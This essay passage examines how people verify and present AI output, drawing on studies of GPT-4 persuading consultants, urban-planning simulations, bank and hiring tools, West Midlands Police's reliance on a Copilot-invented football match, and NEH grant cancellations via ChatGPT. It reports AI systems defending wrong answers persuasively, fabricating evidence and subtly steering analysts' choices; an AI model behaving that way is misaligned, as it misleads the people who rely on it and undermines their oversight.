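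The classification has a weakness too, because under Walsh's categories almost any polite and detailed reply counts as persuasion, including a good one. A human analyst who thought an objection was mistaken might also apologize for the confusion, set out the numbers and keep the recommendation. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports that all 132 attempts at validation led to escalation. The company sells courses on checking AI output, but if its figure is accurate, it may reflect how broad the categories are.

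Downes (2026) doubts that the business problem has a correct answer, and compares GPT-4 to a student who defends a solution against a professor. If he is right, nobody can tell whether GPT-4 should have changed its answer. He also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its successors may respond to challenges differently.

BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Generative AI*, an account of an earlier experiment, also says that the tool's persuasiveness makes it hard to notice when a task doesn't suit it. The consultant study describes that persuasion in detail, but it is better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how those replies affected anyone's judgement.

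### Why a second answer is not a second opinion

A model's confirmation of its own answer would be poor evidence even if the model never tried to persuade anyone. Suppose a model misreads a table in an uploaded file and reports sales of 4.2 million instead of 2.4 million. When the user asks it to confirm the figure, the file and the model's training are the same, so whatever caused the first mistake is likely to cause it again. The model's input now also includes its first answer, because a chat model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation.

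How much a confirmation is worth depends on how often the same check would also confirm a wrong answer. In the following invented example, the model's first answers are right 80% of the time:

| Check | Confirms right answers | Confirms wrong answers | Chance of being right after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if it is sure | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Looking at an independent source | 95% | 10% | 97% |

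Out of 100 answers, the model confirms 76 of the 80 right ones and 18 of the 20 wrong ones, so about 81% of the confirmed answers are right, compared with 80% of all the answers. The independent source also confirms 76 right answers but only two wrong ones. Both checks confirm nearly every right answer, so a user who mostly sees right answers may find them equally reassuring.

When a reviewer challenges a model's answer, a retraction is no more informative than a defence. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tests how six models respond to persuasion and describes earlier research in which models adopted false beliefs under pressure. A consultant who argues with a model might therefore get arguments for a wrong answer or a retraction of a right one, and neither is a good reason to change his mind.

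*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) cites research in which models identified the better of two answers more reliably when they saw both at once than when a user disputed one of them in conversation. A user can therefore open a new chat and paste in both answers without saying who wrote them. This removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but not of the model's training or an error in the file.

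Asking the original question again in a new chat can also help, mainly when the answers differ, as the stored answers to the film questions did. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that misreads a table the same way each time will repeat the same wrong figure.

The consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat and using "judge agents", AI systems that criticize the output of other AI systems. A judge built on a different model from the one it checks will share fewer causes of error with it, but both may have learned the same mistake from the same websites. It would be more useful to give the judge the original documents and have it compare each claim with them.

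### A persuasive paragraph or the exact passage

Skills4Good AI uses an invented example to show the value of going back to the source. A lawyer asks an AI whether an exclusion clause is enforceable, and it says yes and lists three cases. She doubts that one of them supports this answer and asks the AI to check. It thanks her, calls the problem a nuance, and adds three more authorities and a commentary. She then reads the decision itself and finds that it applies only to consumer contracts, whereas her client's contract is commercial.

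The AI's second reply gave her more to read without making the mistake easier to find. A link to the sentence about consumer contracts would have let her find it in under a minute. By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, the paragraph resembles a maze route written out in words, and the link resembles the highlighted line. But their study used mazes, so it would be worth directly comparing persuasive paragraphs with links to exact passages on real office work.

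Lijo's model of checking gives a rough estimate of how much such a link might help. In the earlier example, where an error took 5 minutes to find and the tool erred in 1% of cases, a sensible worker caught only about 15% of errors. If links to exact passages cut the 5 minutes to half a minute, checking is worthwhile once the tool's error rate exceeds about 0.085%, and the same worker should catch about 92% of errors. The times are made up, but the results suggest that easier checks could do more than reminders to be careful.

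Links to sources don't help when readers don't open them or misunderstand what they find. Dermatologists, for example, took passages cited by CORA as support for a wrong answer. The linked passage must therefore be short and specific enough to settle the question. A link to an 80-page guideline saves the reader almost no work and may still make the answer look well supported.

A cited passage can also be genuine and relevant but incomplete. An AI might correctly quote a staff handbook that allows 20 days of leave, but miss an amendment that raised it to 25. A reader who opened the link to the handbook would confirm the quotation and still have the wrong number. To catch this kind of error, someone has to search for what the AI left out, and the link doesn't help with that.

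Some answers cannot be checked against a source. When a tool forecasts which clothing brand will grow fastest, a consultant can verify the sales figures behind the forecast but not the forecast itself. For such forecasts, the consultant would learn more from a record of the tool's earlier predictions and their outcomes than from further explanation.

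## How experts present AI output to others: two field studies

A consultant can check a sales forecast after a year, but a regional planner's forecast may reach twenty years ahead, and the officials who vote on the plan know it mostly from the planner's slides and maps. In the film experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people received AI answers directly, and the answers made them more confident and less accurate. Officials in a planning meeting instead receive AI output through an expert, who decides how certain it will look.

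### One simulation in two planning offices

Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, compared two planning organizations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Since 1962, federal law has required urban areas of more than 50,000 people to have an organization of this kind for long-range planning. Both organizations used UrbanSim, a simulation that predicts how a policy would affect a region over about twenty years. It combines models of where households settle, what developers build, how land prices change and how people travel, and it gives results for individual plots of land. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) reports that the research included 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation.

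Leonardi and Leavell define "artificial certainty" as "the illusion that complex future outcomes are definitively knowable". For example, a map can show the houses on a particular street in twenty years, but nobody can know which houses will be there, because that depends on future interest rates, elections and family decisions. Even if the houses on the map are built, the certainty was artificial, because nobody had grounds for it when the map was made.

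Planners had this problem before AI. In *Mental Barriers to Learning and Creativity in Transportation Planning*, an older article about Southern California, Richmond complained that analysts relied too much on quantitative techniques because these gave "an illusion of science and certainty". UrbanSim added far more detail and made highly speculative scenarios look as polished as more reliable predictions, much as a language model writes right and wrong answers in the same fluent prose.

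### Detail, participation and meaning

The two offices differed in how much detail they showed. Ocean's planners used 3D graphics and told the public how fine-grained the data were and how sophisticated the computation was. Mountain's planners limited the detail and used ordinary charts, partly for practical reasons. One Mountain modeller said that policymakers who get too many details "will skim it and trash it", which is a good reason to be brief but is unrelated to uncertainty.

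They also differed in how they involved stakeholders (the residents, officials and others affected by a plan). Mountain kept discussions of what people wanted for the region separate from the modelling, and limited laypeople's role in it. At Ocean, stakeholders became so absorbed in the simulated region that they stopped distinguishing it clearly from the real one.

Finally, the two groups of planners presented the model differently. According to Leavell, Ocean's experts said "this will happen", while Mountain's presented UrbanSim as one of several tools, subordinate to their own judgement. Leonardi and Leavell describe this as the difference between a representation *of* the future and a representation *for* the future. People who see a map of a new suburb as a representation *of* the future take it as a prediction, while those who see it as a representation *for* the future can use it to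 ask whether people in the region want a suburb there and which bus routes it would need.

Ocean's planners had expected impressive output to help them, or at least presented it as if they did. Instead, they became increasingly marginal, and their audiences neither understood nor cared what they contributed. If the screen already shows what will happen, planners have little left to interpret. Mountain's stakeholders still saw the forecasts as abstract, and its planners kept their influence.

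An organization can listen for the same change in its own meetings. Leonardi and Leavell (2024), in *How the map becomes the territory*, suggest two signs that people have begun to mistake a model for the world: speakers say "this will happen" instead of "this might happen" and nobody objects, and nobody asks to change the model's assumptions and run it again. They compare such a model to a shop's dressing-room mirror that makes customers look slightly slimmer. Customers trust the mirror and buy the clothes because its distortion isn't obvious, as a funhouse mirror's is.

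### Did Mountain's restraint make its plans better?

The study doesn't resolve this, because it examined the planners' authority, not the accuracy of their forecasts. Ocean's confident pictures may turn out to be more accurate than Mountain's cautious charts. UrbanSim's *How well do urban models predict the future of cities?* says that a model should realistically capture the growth, stability and decline of neighbourhoods. A planner could test this by starting the simulation from 2005 data and comparing its results with today's neighbourhoods.

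Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is a weaker test than it seems, because belief in a forecast can help to fulfil it. If a region builds a road to the place where its model predicts growth, the road may attract the growth. Leonardi and Leavell's essay gives the example of the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which was inaccurate when it appeared in 1973. Prices moved closer to its predictions as traders began to use it.

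There were only two sites, so differences other than presentation could also explain why one group of planners kept its influence and the other lost it. The data are also old. Leonardi already had them when Leavell was a doctoral student, and the journal received the manuscript in September 2023. Planners controlled what people saw of UrbanSim, whereas a council member today can ask a chatbot for a forecast before the meeting. An expert's restraint would probably achieve less now.

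A sceptic could also point out that planners benefit from telling people that the future is uncertain and needs expert interpretation, since they are paid to interpret it. Leonardi and Leavell argue that expert authority keeps uncertainty visible, but Mountain preserved that authority partly by keeping laypeople out of the modelling. A resident who knew that the model counted jobs at a factory due to close would have had less chance to say so. Excluding laypeople also conflicted with the aims of UrbanSim's creators, who had hoped that the software would make planning more democratic.

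Hiding detail also doesn't necessarily leave people with the right amount of doubt. Leavell says that Mountain's charts conveyed "a believable level of uncertainty", but a believable level can still be too high or too low. In the paper's own example of good practice, nurses summarize the condition of critically ill children for doctors deciding whether to accept a transfer. If the summary sounds too certain, the doctors may accept a transfer too early, and if it sounds too doubtful, they may delay lifesaving care.

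Planners could answer the sceptic better by publishing ranges. They could run the simulation many times with different assumptions and report, for example, an 80% chance that a district will gain between 4,000 and 9,000 households. Anyone could later check whether about 80% of such ranges contained the true figure. This check would expose a planner who exaggerated the uncertainty to seem indispensable, because nearly all of that planner's ranges would contain the true figure.

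### Explaining a decision that one cannot change

Planners at Mountain could decide how much weight to give UrbanSim, but the experts studied in *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) could not easily overrule an AI's decisions and still had to explain them to clients. The researchers observed loan consultants at a large German bank for about 31 days, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company for 170 days, and recruiters at a consumer goods company for 180 days. They also interviewed the experts and their clients.

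In 2017, the bank's management handed loan decisions to a machine-learning tool. Consultants entered a customer's data and clicked "make a decision". After a refusal, the tool produced a page of bulleted reasons, which often puzzled the consultants. One asked how someone with an above-average income and no debts could have an "unstable financial situation".

Consultants kept this page from customers, for instance by not turning the screen towards them, and gave their own reasons. One found it convenient to say that inflation or the currency market had led to new income thresholds, and added, "How should the customer know?" Another told a customer that the problem was his credit history. When he said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that the customer must have a negative entry he didn't know about.

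Claude's textbook account of its addition did no harm, but a bank customer may act on an invented reason, such as by spending weeks trying to correct a credit record that played no part in the refusal. An invented reason can also hide a mistake. Suppose a consultant types an income of €52,000 as €25,000, and the tool refuses the loan and lists low income as the reason. A customer who saw the page would notice the error. But Mayer and colleagues found that when the page listed low income and the consultant thought the income was above average, the consultant gave the customer a generic explanation instead. The contradiction should have made somebody check the data.

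Showing the customer the bank's page would at least have given them information connected to the decision. The explanation might still have been unfaithful, because the page only approximated the model's reasons.

The consultants had reasons to improvise. They had to explain decisions that management no longer let them make, and they had no practical way to find out how the tool had reached them. Customers still regarded them as experts and expected an explanation. The consultants also feared that if customers learned how little they decided, people would apply online and the bank would no longer need them. A seed sorter described a simpler motive, saying "you feel a bit stupid" when a colleague asks how the model decided and you don't know.

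### Explanations that clients accepted

The seed company's machines used X-rays and other imaging to examine each seed, then sorted it immediately, so nobody could overturn a decision. The sorters, who had previously judged seeds by eye and hand, had to explain the results to the managers who organized shipping. At first they also made up reasons. One admitted to mentioning colour or size "even if that was not the reason from the model".

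The managers soon complained, because "colour" didn't tell them which country a batch would suit. The sorters began to study the machine's images and learned, for instance, that uneven chlorophyll could mean uneven germination. They discussed the images with the managers in weekly meetings and ran small projects to compare image features with how the seeds performed in the field.

Recruiters were open about using AI. Senior managers had long doubted the recruiters' judgement, so when a tool began scoring candidates' personalities in 2018, the recruiters included its scores and graphs in their presentations. They didn't fully understand this output themselves, and one couldn't tell whether a chart showed a candidate's strongest or weakest traits.

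When hiring managers asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad, the recruiters spent four months working with the developers on a new automatic report. The recruiters wrote descriptions of the scores and chose the groups of high- and low-performing employees to compare candidates with. They then presented the report as a neutral product of the technology. Mayer and colleagues call this "calibrating", which here doesn't mean matching confidence to accuracy. The hiring managers didn't learn how much the recruiters had shaped the report, just as the bank customers didn't learn how much the software had decided.

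| Experts | First explanations | Later explanations | Clients' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan consultants | Own reasons, AI output hidden | The same | Doubtful but rarely objected; some considered another bank |
| Seed sorters | Own reasons, AI output hidden | AI images combined with knowledge of seeds | Relied on the sorters more |
| Recruiters | AI scores and graphs | Redesigned reports with comparisons | Used the reports to question and choose candidates |

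Mayer and colleagues attribute the improvement to sorters' and recruiters' repeated contact with the same managers, whose complaints they heard. But a bank customer might apply for a loan only once in several years, and the consultant learns nothing from a customer who says "I guess you know best" and then tries a competitor.

The recruiters displayed AI output because managers didn't respect their judgement, which suggests another explanation for what happened at Ocean. If Ocean's planners already had little standing, they may have used vivid graphics to gain some. Their weak position would then have been partly a cause of the presentation as well as a result of it. Displaying AI output helped the recruiters, at least at first. Mayer and colleagues suspect that it could erode the recruiters' authority in the long run, because managers can't value work they don't know about, but the fieldwork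 ended too early to tell.

### Acceptance is not evidence of correctness

The researchers studied whether clients accepted decisions, not whether the decisions were right, and they don't report whether people with high scores did well in the job. A senior manager who doubted one candidate's motivation still wanted to hire her, partly because her AI score was the highest of all. Recruiters' appraisals depended on how many of their candidates passed interviews. If a high score makes managers more willing to approve a candidate, the pass rate will rise even if the candidates are no better, and the company may take this as proof that the tool works. Having managers record their own judgement before they see the score would prevent this.

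Even the sorters' explanations, the best of the three, were sometimes used to dismiss complaints. When buyers complained about seed, managers asked a sorter for "proof" that it was good, and in some cases they blamed the buyer for poor storage or care and refused a refund. The managers may have been right, but complaints are one of the few ways the company can learn that its machine has passed bad seed. Another sorter had decided that the model was better than he was because buyers were happy with seed he would have judged differently. Counting buyers' praise as evidence for the machine while explaining away their complaints is confirmation bias, and a company that does this will think well of the machine whatever the quality of the seed.

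The bank hoped that its tool would reduce defaults, but a lower default rate wouldn't prove that the tool's refusals were correct. Suppose a bank lends to 900 of 1,000 applicants and 45 default, a rate of 5%. A stricter tool approves only 600 of the 900, and 18 default, a rate of 3%. Of the 300 others, 27 would have defaulted and 273 would have repaid. The bank can't find out how many would have repaid unless it lends to some of the people the tool refuses, perhaps a small random sample. The seed company can check its machine's rejections more cheaply, by planting some of the rejected seeds.

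### When experts take the AI's choices for their own

The loan consultants and seed sorters sometimes knew that their reasons were not the model's. In all three organizations, the experts at least knew that the tool had made the decision, but experts who work with AI agents may lose track of which judgements were theirs. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 50 professional analysts used an agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst faced five choices between two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, without telling the analysts.

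The analysts followed the agent's preference in almost all their decisions. Later, about half of those surveyed said the final recommendation reflected their own ideas more than the AI's. Following the agent was not a mistake, because both options were reasonable. But an analyst who had to justify the choice of crop yield per hectare to a client might sincerely describe it as a professional judgement, even though a random draw had largely determined it. A saved record of the session would show who had suggested it first.

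## West Midlands Police and the football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended barring supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The force's written case mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had made it up. The analysts in the Anthropic study knew that they were working with AI, but the force's chief constable twice told Parliament that AI was not involved.

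Two official inquiries have reconstructed what happened. Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of the police forces of England and Wales, reported to the Home Secretary in January 2026 after 20 interviews and a review of about 200 documents. He described his views as preliminary in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary inquiry, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), followed in February.

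### From a video call to a ban

The match was due on 6 November 2025, and the police had good reason to expect trouble. In early September they received high-confidence intelligence of local tension, including a call for people to "arm themselves". Fans of Legia Warsaw had caused serious disorder at Aston Villa in 2023. Even so, the force at first planned for Maccabi's supporters to attend.

On 1 October, a West Midlands Police officer held a video call with the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. According to the committee, the Dutch accounts broadly agree that Maccabi fans caused some disorder first, and that some local people then responded with antisemitic violence. After the call and a review of official Dutch reports, the force came to oppose admitting away fans. On 2 October, a terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue made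 the decision even more consequential.

The force put its case to Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on conditions for public events. On 7 October the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics, briefed the group orally. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in this briefing apart from a colleague's mistake about how many flags had burned in Amsterdam. On 8 October the gold commander, in charge of strategy, asked the group to review whether away supporters should attend. The group's chair replied on 9 October that the proposal had met with "challenge" and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander's reply on 10 October contained false and exaggerated statements about Amsterdam.

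On 16 October, after another oral briefing that did not repeat those statements, the group advised that Maccabi's fans should not get tickets. The Prime Minister called this "the wrong decision". Amid wide public criticism, the chair asked the police to set out their information in writing for a meeting on 24 October, which was to be "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander's report for that meeting repeated errors from the 10 October letter and added new ones, including the West Ham match, and the ban stayed in place.

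### One invention and eight exaggerations

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report for 24 October and one more in the letter of 10 October, which is in the last row here:

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch police said 1,200; West Midlands records of their briefing said about 2,000 |
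| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police ran several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police said one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver; fans also damaged vehicles |
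| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |
| Fans set fire to Palestinian flags | There was one report of one person trying to burn one flag |

Every error except the West Ham match made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse. If each of these eight errors had been equally likely to exaggerate or understate, the chance of all eight exaggerating would have been 1 in 256. This suggests a slant but doesn't prove one, because Cooke listed only some of the inaccuracies and one bad source could account for several. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly officers presented them. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part.

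### Which errors came from Copilot?

The West Ham match is the clearest case. Someone from the force told the inspectors that it came from a Copilot search and was "an AI hallucination". Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had beaten the Greek club Olympiacos 1–0 on the date given for the match (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

The committee went further than Cooke. It saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had also originated in a Copilot query, and it found that the letter of 10 October contained material from an AI search. It did not publish the query or say which claims came from it. It questioned the letter's statements that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 officers, that "people were thrown into the river", and that the disorder was well organized and aimed at Muslim communities.

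Yet Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, had told the committee in December that the Dutch commanders said all of this on the call. They may have said some of it, and Copilot may have returned something similar. Officers may later have confused what they had heard with what they had read. The notes taken by the officer on the call might have settled the matter, but he threw them away after turning them into an email, and nobody had recorded the call.

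Other errors can be explained without AI. Guildford said the figure of 5,000 officers was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about how many were needed over three or four days. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. On either account, a person took an estimate, or a figure about Paris, and presented it as a fact about Amsterdam.

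Mann thought that the figure of 500–600 fans also came from careless addition. By his account, 50 to 70 fans were in a confrontation with taxi drivers, while about 400 others were in a casino with people waiting outside to ambush them. The total of 450 to 470 doesn't fully explain the police figure, but if Mann is right, the force counted hundreds of potential victims as attackers.

Guildford said that the West Ham match had no material effect on the report, and he was probably right on that point. The Amsterdam claims mattered much more, and Copilot was only one of their sources. Some news coverage has still blamed Copilot for the ban. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban Maccabi*, for example, reports that the force presented the match as evidence of a pattern of concern, but the passage Mann read to MPs described it only as Maccabi's most recent match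 in the UK and alleged no disorder.

Checking the invented match could still have exposed the other errors. If Maccabi had really played in London two years earlier, the Metropolitan Police would have known how its fans behaved, so West Midlands Police should have asked them. A single phone call would have revealed that there was no match. It might also have led the force to Maccabi's real visits to Chelsea and Stoke, which it did not ask the local police about either.

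### Searching for one side of the story

Confirmation bias can affect an investigation from the start, when someone decides where to look. Maccabi had played 103 away matches in European competitions, according to Mann. West Midlands Police obtained some information about other matches, but Cooke found that the Dutch were the only foreign police it spoke to. It made sense to consult them, since Amsterdam had seen the worst recent trouble. However, one bad night shows that trouble is possible, but not how often it happens. The force could have put the same questions to police in every city that hosted Maccabi's last ten away matches.

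Uneven checking can also distort a file even if every check is honest. Suppose an officer collects ten favourable statements about a club's fans and ten unfavourable ones, and three in each group are false. He believes the fans are dangerous, so the favourable statements surprise him. He checks them all and removes the three false ones. The unfavourable statements seem obvious, so he doesn't check them. His file now has ten statements against the fans and seven for them, and the three false statements left are all against them. He can still truthfully say that he checked his material and wrote nothing he knew to be false.

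AI can make this worse by speeding up the collection of statements but not the checking of them. The officer could ask for another ten violent incidents and get them in seconds, in sentences ready to paste into a report. The wording of his question would influence which side got the additional material. A language model may also supply an answer where an ordinary search would find nothing. Guildford told MPs in January that an officer had searched football intelligence systems for earlier matches, found nothing, and then "basically Googled". He later withdrew the part about Google. If the rest is correct, the force first had an accurate search result showing no earlier match, then replaced it with a specific match that never took place.

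The force also consulted mostly one side. It heard many objections to the match and to the presence of Israeli fans, but did not speak to representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community until after recommending the ban. It had consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, but the charity's representative warned that he did not speak for the local community. He also said a ban would feel like an attack on Jews, whether or not they supported Maccabi. The committee thought earlier conversations with the local community might have given the police a different view of the fans.

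Contrary evidence from the Netherlands also made little difference. The Dutch police disputed the claims in *The Sunday Times* in November. Guildford told MPs that he believed his own officer's account of the call and suspected that the Dutch had been under a lot of local pressure. He had some basis for this suspicion, because Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara said the Dutch commanders had told him of pressure "from city hall". But the mayor of Amsterdam's letter of November 2024 and a Dutch inspectorate's report of May 2025 had already given broadly the same account as the Dutch police, so the Dutch had not changed their story because of the argument over Birmingham.

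Mann wanted the fans to be searched in London and brought to the stadium by coach under police escort. He told MPs that the fans' racist chants and use of flares were real risks. This makes his criticism of the police evidence more credible, though he too was arguing for a particular outcome.

### Did the reasons come after the decision?

The report for 24 October looks like post hoc rationalization. The group had already advised a ban, and politicians were attacking the ban when the police produced a longer and more alarming case for it. Mann agreed when an MP suggested that the facts had changed to fit the decision. The committee concluded that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban".

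Whether the false claims were supplied only after the decision depends on whose decision is meant. The safety advisory group's chair had the letter of 10 October, which included AI material, six days before the group advised a ban. The group also planned to reconsider the matter on 24 October, so the written report was at least formally evidence for a new decision. Some of the false claims could therefore have influenced the group both times.

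On 8 October the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, told the Home Office that the working assumption was that there would be no away fans. The gold commander's letter two days later defended a position the force already held. Neither inquiry published the date of the Copilot query about Amsterdam. If it came before 7 October, the results may have helped to produce that position. If it came after the chair asked for a clearer rationale, the force was using Copilot to find support for that position.

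Cooke assumed that both commanders already had the inaccuracies in mind when they chose their recommendation. This is plausible for the Amsterdam claims, because several resemble what Guildford says the officer heard on 1 October. It is less convincing for the West Ham match, which neither inquiry found in any document before the written report. On the published evidence, the force added the match to a case it had already made.

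Another way to test a reason is to ask whether the decision would have been the same without it. The decision would almost certainly have been the same without the West Ham match. It is much harder to say what the police would have done with an accurate account of Amsterdam, because the force's assessment of events there was the "tipping point" that led it to recommend a ban. An accurate account would still have included attacks on taxis and racist chants. The Dutch police also confirmed saying they would never want Maccabi in Amsterdam again, though they explained that they were referring to the clashes between fans and locals, not just the fans' behaviour.

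Although the risk was real, the police could have responded without recommending a ban, by keeping the fans separate from local people, as Mann proposed and as forces often do at other matches. Cooke accepted that the fixture was high-risk, but called the ban "wholly exceptional" and thought the force should have challenged the recommendation more internally.

The police's public explanations of the ban strayed furthest from their actual reasons. The recording of the 16 October meeting shows that the group considered several factors, including the likelihood of protests, but in media interviews officers focused on the Maccabi fans. The silver commander also told officers preparing for the match that the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans". The force had high-confidence intelligence about threats from people in Birmingham, but played it down and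 emphasised much weaker claims about the visitors.

The force told Cooke that it had left the other factors out of a press release to avoid increasing local tension. He attributed the imbalance in its communications to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion, although the force's explanation suggests that at least this omission was deliberate. Copilot had nothing to do with the omission, and the press release would still have given the public an incomplete explanation even if everything it said about Amsterdam had been true.

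### Why nobody stopped the errors

West Midlands Police had a dedicated intelligence structure, but not all the material in the written report passed through it. The commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. Cooke concluded that the force had failed to validate all the information it relied on. He also noted that approval came from "the most senior level of the force". Such approval is useful only if someone checks the claims against their sources. The official Dutch reports, which the force had already assessed, would have been enough to correct the statements about the canal and the injured officers.

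The safety advisory group asked good questions, but the answers made its position worse. The chair wanted a clearer rationale and got the letter of 10 October. The chair then asked for written information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and got the report with the West Ham match. Similarly, when consultants challenged GPT-4, it gave them more supporting material each time they objected. The committee said that the group had allowed the police to "further harden their evidence". Asking for the source of each claim would have been more useful, because an entry marked "Copilot", or one with no source, would have been easy to spot.

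Guildford told MPs that the UK Football Policing Unit had reviewed the force's intelligence and supported its decisions. But the unit's review is dated 21 October and the written report is dated 23 October, so the review could not have caught errors that first appeared in the report. When a document changes after approval, organizations can easily assume that the approval covers the changes.

The elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, had the information to challenge the force. Speaking to MPs on 1 December, he quoted at length from the Dutch inspectorate's report, which contradicted the force's account. In the same session he said he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, though his inquiries were continuing.

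*The Sunday Times* obtained the written report and found problems with it by asking the Dutch police. The newspaper published its findings in late November, after the match.

### "We do not use AI"

On 1 December, an MP asked Guildford whether the West Ham match had come from an AI search. He replied "No, not at all" and attributed it to "social media scraping". On 6 January he returned with a note on the subject, told MPs "We do not use AI", and said the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot, and that he had learned this while the force was preparing material for the inspectorate.

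The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it. Colleagues had disclosed the use of AI within the force by 6 January but had not told him. The committee still criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because he had known since 1 December that MPs were interested in the use of AI.

According to the committee, the use of Copilot was unauthorized. Guildford, the chief constable, may therefore have sincerely believed that his force did not use AI, but a rule against using a tool is not evidence that nobody uses it. Such a rule can also make errors harder to trace, because employees who break it have a reason to keep quiet. Guildford gave Parliament two successive explanations of the mistake, and both were wrong. Cooke's inspectors heard the correct explanation from someone else in the force. Before the first hearing, Guildford could have asked whoever wrote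 the sentence about West Ham to show him its source.

### The investigations in 2026

Guildford retired in January 2026, after the Home Secretary said she no longer had confidence in him. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), opened an investigation the same month. On 26 August, having examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, it announced that it had notified Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. It saw an indication that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It is investigating the other two officers for potential misconduct.

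The allegation that directly involves AI is that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The officer who led work on the written report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to ensure that it was scrutinised enough. None of this is proven, and the IOPC says its notices do not necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

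The watchdog also said in its announcement that the briefing presented on 24 October "underpinned" the ban. That is hard to reconcile with the group's advice of 16 October, unless the watchdog meant the decision to keep the ban after it was reconsidered. The investigation may clarify the order of events, which affects how much harm the errors in the briefing could have done.

Cooke's letter was interim, and he warned that his views could change as new information arrived. He planned to examine six other forces for the final report. The government was still awaiting the results in its response to MPs, published in April as the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026). Hancock's *HMICFRS updates and overview of publications* (2026) lists the inspectorate's notable reports from February to July but does not include the final report. The Home Office's *Inspection of police forces’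 contributions to safety advisory groups* page has only the January letter, so the inspectorate's published findings on the case remain preliminary.

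## Two US agencies whose reasons failed in court

West Midlands Police had to explain its reasons to MPs and inspectors, but a US federal agency may have to defend its reasons before a judge, who can order it to hand over emails and spreadsheets and can block its actions. In 2026, federal judges ruled against two agencies over grant decisions. In one case, officials had used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling humanities projects. In the other, the health department had supported new grant conditions with studies that apparently don't exist.

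### From a prompt to a cancelled grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museums and documentaries. Outside experts review each application, staff make a recommendation, and a council of mostly private citizens advises the agency's chair, who decides. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million in total. An official with about two decades at the agency could think of only "a couple" of earlier cancellations.

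*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. McMahon was the federal judge in the lawsuits by grantees and scholarly associations. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with subjects including "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff then reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

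In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived at the agency from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grant administration or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted some grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

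Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and add a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications, the agency's reviews of them or the projects' websites.

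One of the grants supported a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials to favour plastics, and added "#DEI". The explanation is a fair summary of the project, but it contains nothing about diversity, equity or inclusion. It is also about 175 characters long, well over the limit.

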